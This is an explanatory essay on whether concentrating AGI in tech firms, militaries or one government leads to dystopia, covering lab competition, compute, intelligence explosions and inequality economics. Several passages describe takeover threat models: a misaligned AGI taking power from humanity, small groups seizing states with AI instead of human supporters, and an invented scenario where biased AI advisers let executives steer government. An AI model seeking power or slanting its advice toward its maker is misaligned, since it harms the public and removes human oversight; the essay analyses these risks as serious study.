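# Would concentrating AGI in big tech, the military or one government lead to dystopia?

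## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. Many people who warn about AGI worry about whether it would obey, and what it would do if it did not. Others argue that AGI would lead to dystopia if too few people controlled it. A dystopia here means a society in which most people live under conditions they would not choose and cannot change. The kind of dystopia would depend on who controlled AGI.

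Janet Adams, chief operating officer of the AI and blockchain project SingularityNET, made this argument briefly in an interview at the Future Blockchain Summit in Dubai in October 2023. She said that big technology companies would use AGI "for the profit of the few", that military development of it could be "existential for humanity", and that a single government that had it would gain unprecedented power. Cointelegraph published the interview on 20 October as *How decentralization can mitigate 'dystopic' artificial intelligence risks* (2023).

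Adams asserted these risks without arguing for them. She did not explain how profits for a few would lead to lasting inequality, why an army with AGI would fight rather than deter, or what would stop voters and courts from restraining a government. She also had a commercial interest in the remedy she proposed, which was to decentralise AI with blockchains. SingularityNET sells a decentralised AI marketplace and a crypto token, AGIX, which she discussed with The Cryptonomist. This does not make her wrong, but it means her word alone should not count for much.

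Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It is a stronger notion than AGI, although writers often switch between the two terms. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Compute means the computing hardware and operations used to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its controllers, or people in general, intend. Whose intentions it pursues matters, since an AI that serves its controllers may be very different to live with from one that serves everybody.

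Since 2023, others have supplied the arguments that Adams did not. The fullest general case is *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which problems to spend their careers on. It begins by observing that power today is unequal but still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. One reason is that large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. The leader of such an undertaking has to persuade all those people that it is good, or at least tolerable, but a leader with a big enough AI workforce would not need to. A report on AI-enabled coups by Forethought, a research organisation, works out the most drastic version of this idea, in which a small group seizes a state by relying on AI systems instead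 of human supporters.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has voiced the same fear. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that nobody else would have a say in what it did to society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears*. Altman added that people who are frightened of AI escaping human control may accept such concentration and agree to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

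Altman has not always been so worried. In an earlier interview, he said he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in one or a few hands, but now expected it to make everybody who embraced it more powerful (The Singju Post, *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show*). By April 2026 he was worried again. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described a choice between a future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and committed OpenAI to the latter. In November he said AI could go badly wrong if people lose control to the machines or if "one person or company or country gets way too powerful" (TechRadar, *'We can't get it back'*).

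Altman runs one of the companies that the argument is about. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed. Wheatley reads the August remarks as a veiled attack on a rival, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for more government regulation. So the remarks are good evidence that insiders find the danger worth talking about, but they don't reliably show how large it is, which has to be judged from the reasoning behind the argument.

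### The argument in four steps

Leave out the particular villains, and the argument has a common form:

1. A few people or organisations hold AGI, and nobody else has anything comparable.
2. Holding it gives them power over everyone else.
3. The checks that restrain powerful people today fail to restrain them.
4. They use the power badly, and nobody can take it back.

Whether anyone could hold AGI more or less alone depends on how large a lead one developer can get and how long it lasts. 80,000 Hours puts most weight here on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, making progress rapid and self-reinforcing. The first developer to automate its research might pull away from competitors who were only months behind. But the explosion might also stall or never start, allowing competitors to catch up. If commercial competition stays strong, ordinary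 customers would keep getting better models, and the gap between the best-equipped people and everyone else might even narrow.

80,000 Hours distinguishes between having AGI that can get a great deal done and having power over others, such as the ability to give orders to a parliament. It describes several ways a group could get from the first to the second. The group might use AI to seize an existing institution, or grow so rich that it could buy institutions or ignore them. It might also interfere with other people's ability to understand events and organise against it, for instance through AI advisers with a slight bias towards the company that made them. Each of these makes the others easier, since wealth can buy influence that then protects the wealth. Even so, a group that captured one government would still face all the others. No institution today makes all the important decisions,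 so even a successful power grab could leave a group far from controlling the future.

The checks include elections, courts, competitors, rival states and the need for employees and soldiers to cooperate. People designed most of these for a world that runs on human labour, with abilities spread fairly evenly. Whether these checks would fail is perhaps the most open question of the four. Almost everybody stands to lose if a small group takes over, including most of the people who are powerful now, and they would fight to keep what they have. 80,000 Hours fears that they would not see the danger in time because AI progress was too fast or too secret.

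There are two familiar reasons to expect the power to be used badly. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler who starts out well-meaning has little reason to stay that way once nobody can remove him. 80,000 Hours calls this part of its reasoning "more brittle" than the plain intuition that a handful of people should not control the future. Its argument that the power would be permanent is more specific to AI. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's values after he dies. And a power with no rivals left has no foreign enemy to bring it down. This result is usually called lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that its beneficiaries can keep in place for a very long time.

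Since the conclusion needs all four steps, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose someone thinks each step has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is made up, and the steps have causes in common. For example, a very fast intelligence explosion would lengthen the lead, increase the power and leave the checks less time to work. Estimates for all four steps should therefore be higher for someone who expects such an explosion and lower for someone who doesn't, so much of the disagreement about concentrated AGI comes from disagreement about the speed of AI progress.

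Adams's three branches fill in this form differently. If big technology companies control AGI, their power is at first economic, because income moves from people who work to people who own machines. The checks on this power are competition and taxation, so the branch fails if rival companies compete the profits away or if governments tax the profits and share them out. It must also explain why inequality would amount to dystopia, since AI might produce so much wealth that even people with no political influence lived better than today's rich.

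A government already has an army, a police force and the right to tax, so it takes little explanation to see how AGI would give it power over people. The risk of dystopia depends almost entirely on whether its own laws, officials and voters could still restrain it.

The military branch fits the form least well. A war can be a catastrophe even if nobody has a monopoly on AGI or gains permanent power. AGI only has to make somebody more willing to attack, and this might be a rival who fears what the holder is about to become. Complete concentration could even reduce the risk of war. 80,000 Hours lists among the possible benefits of concentrated power that great powers would no longer risk war with each other if one country held all the power. If that is right, the danger of war would come before anyone had won.

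In practice the branches would probably overlap. 80,000 Hours tells an invented story in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 executives from Apex and another AI company are steering every major decision through their AI systems' advice, without ever having had to seize anything. One could call this rule by a company or rule by a government, and military rivalry set it off. An invented story is not evidence, but this one illustrates a practical difficulty, which is that preventing one kind of power grab can make another easier. Tighter government oversight of AI companies, for example, might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

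### Why solving alignment would not remove the danger

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that successful alignment, which would make AGI reliably do what people intend, could increase the danger from AGI's owners.

They start from a dilemma. If AGI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its designers did not intend, it would have a reason to take power and resources from humanity, because these are useful for almost any goal. If it were capable enough, it might succeed. If AGI is aligned, the danger comes from its operators. They quote the philosopher Simon Friederich, who writes that "completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do what its operators want". If the operators want to rule, the AGI will help them do it. Alignment therefore removes an obstacle to using AGI to set up a dictatorship, because a disobedient AGI would not carry out the dictator's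 plans.

Both halves of the dilemma assume that AGI would be capable enough to overpower humanity. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could do this should also believe that a few people in control of an aligned one could. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build this assumption into their definition of AGI as AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, which is close to what others call superintelligence. The argument is weaker for AI that only matches human experts, and it then has to rely on the millions of fast copies that a large stock of compute could run.

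They acknowledge a gap in the dilemma. Alignment always means alignment with some group, A. An AGI aligned with A gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how far it might frustrate them. But if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, it no longer follows from the definition that alignment leads to misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees, and partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover without making the AI a perfect instrument of A. They conclude that the risks of misuse and takeover form a tradeoff that depends on the methods and circumstances, not a strict dilemma.

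In practice they think the tradeoff is probably real. The main alignment techniques are general tools for making a model behave as somebody wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The procedure doesn't specify whose preferences to use. The developers of a related technique, constitutional AI, which uses an AI model's feedback in place of people's, acknowledged that it also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". And a model that starts out aligned with everyone may not stay that way, because a small amount of further training can overwrite the earlier training.

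Designers could try to train AGI to refuse such uses, even when its owners order them. A highly capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might well succeed. But hardly anyone wants to buy an assistant that resists instructions, and safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting AI that people can correct. If overseers can correct an AI's goals, they can also replace them.

Misalignment may even offer some protection at present. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power would be less willing to attempt a takeover with AI if they thought the AI might turn on them. Reliable alignment would remove that worry. It would also make the AI's designers very valuable to anyone able to coerce them, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name governments, corporations and dictators among those who might try.

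## How concentrated is the development of advanced AI today?

The first step of the argument requires that a few organisations hold AGI while nobody else has anything comparable. No model on sale to the public is AGI yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. We can still ask how many organisations are in a position to build AGI and how far ahead the leading one is.

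Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Three firms with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% give 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so a market with only three firms far exceeds that threshold even if they compete fiercely. For the argument about AGI, going from three firms to one probably matters more than going from ten to three.

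### From chips to customers

The supply of AI chips is very concentrated. Nvidia sells the most, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) valued Nvidia alone at more than $5 trillion, compared with a peak of $1.2 trillion for all the companies in China's AI stock index combined. Nvidia faces competition from its own customers, including Google, which designs its own chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. Although TSMC and ASML don't train frontier models themselves, they and the governments that can put pressure on them can influence which other companies are able to compete to build AGI.

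Bogaart and colleagues also report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country were a single firm, the index would be at least 72² + 10² = 5,284, and it could reach 5,608 if one other country had all the rest. In reality, several competing companies own the American chips. The American share is more worrying for anyone who fears government control of AGI, since one government has jurisdiction over almost three quarters of the hardware.

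Most AI developers rent their compute, largely from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI Now Institute's *Heads I win, tails you lose* argues that these cloud providers are best placed to win because developers need more and more compute and the providers can afford to lose money for years. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also predicts that the industry will become less competitive, since the supply chain and the advantages of scale favour companies that are already large. So far this has not happened with the models themselves. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both began as customers of the big cloud providers.

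Customers can switch easily between AI models. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable", and falling prices suggest that the sellers know this. Baker adds that Chinese models have been taking a growing share of the world market, citing rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Easy switching weakens the standard argument that AI should be a natural monopoly, as railways often were. According to that argument, the firm with the most customers can spread its costs most thinly, because training a model costs a fortune and answering one more question costs very little. Switching could become harder if AI assistants come to know their users so well that a replacement would have to learn everything again.

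### How far apart are the leaders?

Three American companies make the strongest models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI compares models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

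Google is somewhere between three and six months behind Anthropic, depending on how one converts the eight points between Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 into time. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, the best score rises from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that pace, eight points would take a little over six months. However, Anthropic gained the same eight points in about three months, because Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in August, also scored 166.

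The lead also moves between companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. OpenAI held it until June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI by less than one point. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so some of these changes may not be real. Under its newer method, Epoch gives only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

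No one company is best at everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

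### Followers, and how much they copy

The best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model in October scored about the same on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That is a short lag for developers in a country with a tenth of the world's AI compute.

One explanation for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing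 models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks with the US in July. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Whether Chinese developers mostly copy American models or do their own research affects the prospects of monopoly. If they mostly copy, they can keep up only while the leaders let customers use their best models, and a leader that stopped selling access might soon be alone at the frontier. If they mostly do their own research, cutting them off would slow them down without stopping them. Models that American companies keep to themselves offer a test, because it is hard to distil a model without querying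 it. If Chinese developers kept matching those models with the usual delay, copying could not be the main reason.

Both sides in this dispute have a motive for their answer. American officials want tighter restrictions, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The Reuters account is compatible with a middle view that distillation saves trailing developers several months but would do little for one without good researchers.

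### What the developers keep to themselves

Companies can also withhold their most capable models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it instead to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. For the two months before that, one company decided who could use the best available tool to defend their software.

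Since then, the gap between internal and public models has become more regular. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Ten days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published scores for three unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores use Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which runs a few points higher than the public one. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and the strongest internal model scores 186.3. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the internal model is between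 three and four months ahead. An internal model from September scored 181.8, which was already higher than the score of the model customers got in November.

OpenAI also has an unreleased model, which predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does, but Anthropic doesn't have an index score for it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company is ahead or by how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that the companies also run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so they can do more with the same model.

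On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that the companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, there is no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are not affected. A very small group of people knew something that bears on the security of almost everyone, and the rest of the world had to rely on their account. But the two companies made the discovery separately, and if one had been a year ahead of the other, it would probably have made the discovery alone. The episode is therefore evidence of both exclusive access and close rivalry.

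### How a lead of months could become a lasting one

The main reason to expect a monopoly later is the intelligence explosion. AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. A developer that is slightly ahead gets better help with its research slightly earlier, and Cotra points out that the same gap in time then becomes a much larger gap in capability.

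To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and both improve by 15 points a year. The follower is then less than four points behind, a gap many customers would not notice. Now suppose AI takes over the leader's research and the leader improves by 150 points a year. A three-month lag is now almost 38 points. On Anthropic's version of the scale, that is about the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

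However, the follower in this example is still only three months behind. If it can take the same path, it will reach the same capabilities three months later, and the gap will close again once the leader's progress slows. To keep its lead, the leader has to use those three months to secure its position. It could stop selling its best model, so that rivals could neither distil it nor use it for their own research, or it could spend its profits on compute that rivals then couldn't buy. Cotra also considers a company that uses its AI to develop weapons, which concerns power over states more than power in markets. An intelligence explosion therefore gives the leader an opportunity to become a monopoly, and the size of that opportunity depends on the explosion's speed and duration.

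The best evidence on whether the process has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is far less than the tenfold acceleration in the example, but it would already mean that a three-month lead represents twice as much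 progress.

There are several things that might stop the process. One is a shortage of compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half. *My picture of the present in AI* shows the same effect in an earlier estimate, which puts the gain in engineering speed at 1.6 times but the gain in overall progress at only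 1.15 to 1.2 times.

How reassuring this is depends on the formula, which implies that a thousandfold increase in labour would still make progress about 45 times faster with compute fixed. That estimate may be far too high, because if experiments are the bottleneck, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for compute. There is little evidence either way, since nobody has had a thousand times the usual number of researchers.

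Diminishing returns might also end the process, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose a new model is twice as productive a researcher as the last one. The next doubling will come sooner than the last if it is less than twice as hard, but later if it is more than twice as hard, despite the better researcher. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other things. OpenAI's results hint at diminishing returns. METR noted in late November that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text at four to ten times the previous rate since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in their ECI scores.

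Knowledge also spreads between developers through leaks and imitation. Employees take what they know to new jobs, spies steal files, and rivals can learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages of evidence could do that, Anthropic's lead can't be very secure.

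A leading developer might even slow down on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead when leads last only a few months.

### Is compute still the barrier?

Many people have reasonably assumed that the cost of compute would keep the number of frontier developers small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms added another threefold gain each year, and that improvements made after the main training added a further threefold. Compute was the largest of the three, so a rival that couldn't afford it would soon have dropped out.

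By contrast, Kaplan wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He said Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The main AI safety laws in California and New York begin to apply to a developer at 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run.

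*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also shows how much scores can rise while the basic model stays the same. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern with a larger rise, from 127 to 149.

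If a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders thought, more organisations can afford to build one, which should increase competition. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that small, unmonitored projects could also build dangerous models sooner than people had expected. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the very strongest may have used more compute.

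But the cost of a training run excludes the cost of working out how to do it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use it for thousands of experiments before the final run. A follower that has to discover the method itself needs nearly as much hardware as the leader did, while one that already knows it may need rather little. The barrier has partly moved from hardware to knowledge, which is easier to steal than a data centre but also easier to hide. If this is right, a future monopolist would depend more on secrecy than on owning all the chips, and its position would be strong until someone leaked the method.

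### Could mergers do what research has not?

Advanced AI development is currently an oligopoly of close rivals. Two companies are tied for the lead, Google is a few months behind, and Chinese developers are perhaps half a year behind. No developer has the monopoly described in the first step of the argument, so the argument has to be about one that might come later.

A financial crash is a more ordinary way for AI development to become concentrated than an intelligence explosion. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution), Wheeler (2026) compares the AI boom to the building of the American railways and warns that if the boom ends in a similar bust, the dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Such a bust is plausible, since China's AI stock index has already fallen by 40% and Baker reports that more and more analysts and investors expect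 a crash elsewhere.

In a crash, a company that depends on investors to pay for its compute may run out of money, while one with a profitable search engine or online shop can wait and buy what is left. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that consolidation is more likely this time because the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms widely are missing. It names open-weight models as a possible exception, since others could still build on them after their developers had failed.

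Mergers raise the concentration index quickly. In the example with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, merging the two smaller firms would raise it from 3,450 to 5,200. Antitrust authorities could block such a deal, although they might find that hard if the alternative were bankruptcy. There is also a case for allowing it. AEI's *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress* cites evidence that technology mergers often coincide with more research, and that other firms use a technology more widely after a large company has bought it. This may well be true, but faster innovation would not reassure someone who fears that a single company will control AGI.

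Consultants at AlixPartners expect small start-ups to consolidate first, then the smaller cloud companies, with the largest platforms not merging for several years, according to Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation*. That would leave fewer potential challengers but still several giants. Even if one owner controlled every American developer, there would still be Chinese developers about six months behind, though the gap could grow if the new owner found a way to keep its methods secret.

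## Would AGI owned by a few companies deepen inequality?

When Janet Adams warned that big technology companies would use AGI "for the profit of the few", she combined two claims. One is that automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines. The other is that monopoly moves income from everyone else, including the owners of other businesses, to the monopolist's shareholders. Either can happen without the other. If a thousand competing firms sold robots at cost, the robots could still put people out of work, and the income would go to whoever owned the robots. A drug company with a patent can overcharge patients without replacing any workers. Breaking up the AI companies might therefore end the overcharging but leave the effects of automation largely unchanged.

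### How automation could shift income to owners

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Adding machines raises the capital share only if machines replace workers easily enough. Economists usually model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A · (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

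Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is productivity, and α sets how much of the work capital does. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. Suppose that firms compete, so that machines and workers each earn what one more of them would add to output. Then

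capital income ÷ labour income = (α/(1 − α)) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

As machines accumulate, each one has fewer people to work with it, so a machine earns less relative to a worker. If σ is below 1, these relative earnings fall proportionally faster than the number of machines per worker grows, and the owners' share of income shrinks. If σ is above 1, they fall more slowly and the owners' share grows. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the share stays the same.

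For example, suppose capital earns a third of an economy's income, and the number of machines per worker increases 16-fold with nothing else changed.

| σ | Capital share afterwards | Pay per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.1 times as much | 0.13 times as much |
| 1 | 33% | 2.5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 2 | 67% | 2 times as much | 8 times as much |

Pay at least doubles in every case, so a rising capital share doesn't have to make workers poorer. But this example only adds more of the same machines. Automation also lets machines do jobs they couldn't do before, which raises α. In the original economy, raising α from one third to two thirds would halve pay. In the economy with 16 times as many machines and σ at 1, the same change would raise pay by about a quarter, because there would be plenty of machines to do the newly automated jobs.

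Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this. The labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on capital per worker, and they estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They attribute about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. The exact figures deserve some caution because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the results depend on the unit used to measure capital. Average pay can also rise while many people's pay falls.

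Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries, and cite earlier estimates ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. At 0.92, the 16-fold increase in machines would lower the capital share from 33% to 28%. If most of these estimates are right, accumulating machines has by itself tended to reduce inequality between owners and workers.

The economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that AI will end this self-correction. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because the return on machines always fell when there were too many machines for the available workers. A thousand excavators are not worth much to a town with ten drivers. But if the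 excavators could drive and repair themselves, the thousandth would be worth nearly as much as the first, as long as the town still had enough to dig. σ would then rise above 1 and the self-correction would stop.

How far labour's share of income falls depends on whether any essential work still needs people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare two cases in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If AI can do only some essential tasks, those tasks become cheap and people spend a growing share of their money on the ones that still need human workers. Labour is then scarce, and its share eventually recovers to roughly its old level. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero.

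Trammell and Patel reply that the second outcome doesn't require every job to disappear, only that buyers have a machine-made alternative they find acceptable. Some people would presumably still pay for a human nurse or teacher when a good artificial one cost almost nothing. But nobody knows how many would or how much they would pay, and we can't infer this from estimates of σ based on earlier technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets.

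### Who would own the machines?

If most income came from capital, income would be distributed roughly as capital is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everybody owned the same mixture of assets and all income came from them, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

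But people don't own the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and a modest house in Kansas City would gain little from a boom in robots. Shares in companies would probably gain a lot. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of over 0.9 for share ownership. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

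The most valuable AI companies may not be open to ordinary investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, since much of an AI company's value lies in secret technology that small investors can't assess. Large investors can pay experts to assess it, so they earn higher returns. If two equal fortunes grow at 12% and 10% a year, the first will be about two and a half times as large as the second after 50 years. AI might also help small savers, by pooling their money or making private companies cheaper to value, and Trammell and Patel don't claim to know which effect will be larger.

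They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who lacked good equipment. Importing equipment and know-how made those workers much more productive. If factories no longer needed workers, a large workforce would not attract investors. Countries with oil might do better, and the Gulf states are already attracting data centres. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

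This argument applies even if AI companies compete fiercely. A world with fifty AGI developers and today's distribution of wealth could become extremely unequal.

### Would the capital share go all the way to 100%?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel move too quickly from easy substitution of machines for workers to an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income. But for that share to approach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly in everything, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital grows only while the return on another machine covers its depreciation and is high enough that people save instead of spend. If the return falls below that level, capital per worker stops growing, perhaps when capital's share is 60% or 80%.

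We can test this by setting σ = 2, α = 1/3 and A = 1 in the production function. As machines multiply, the return on an extra machine falls, but never below α^(σ/(σ−1)), which is (1/3)², or about 11% a year. If savers want a return of 4% a year and equipment loses 5% of its value each year, a machine has to earn 9%. That is less than 11%, so building more machines is always profitable and the capital share approaches 100%.

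Albrecht mainly argues that fast progress makes equipment obsolete. In three years, an AI chip may still work perfectly even though nobody wants to rent it. If depreciation is 20%, a machine must earn 24%, and investors stop increasing the number of machines per worker when capital's share of income reaches about 46%. If depreciation is 10%, they stop at about 79%.

The 11% floor is proportional to productivity, A, so AI that tripled productivity would raise the floor to 33%, enough to cover even the 20% depreciation. Depreciation would also vary widely between kinds of capital. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30% a year for graphics chips, but the buildings that house the chips and the power lines that supply them last much longer. Nobody has a good forecast of productivity or depreciation in an economy run by AGI.

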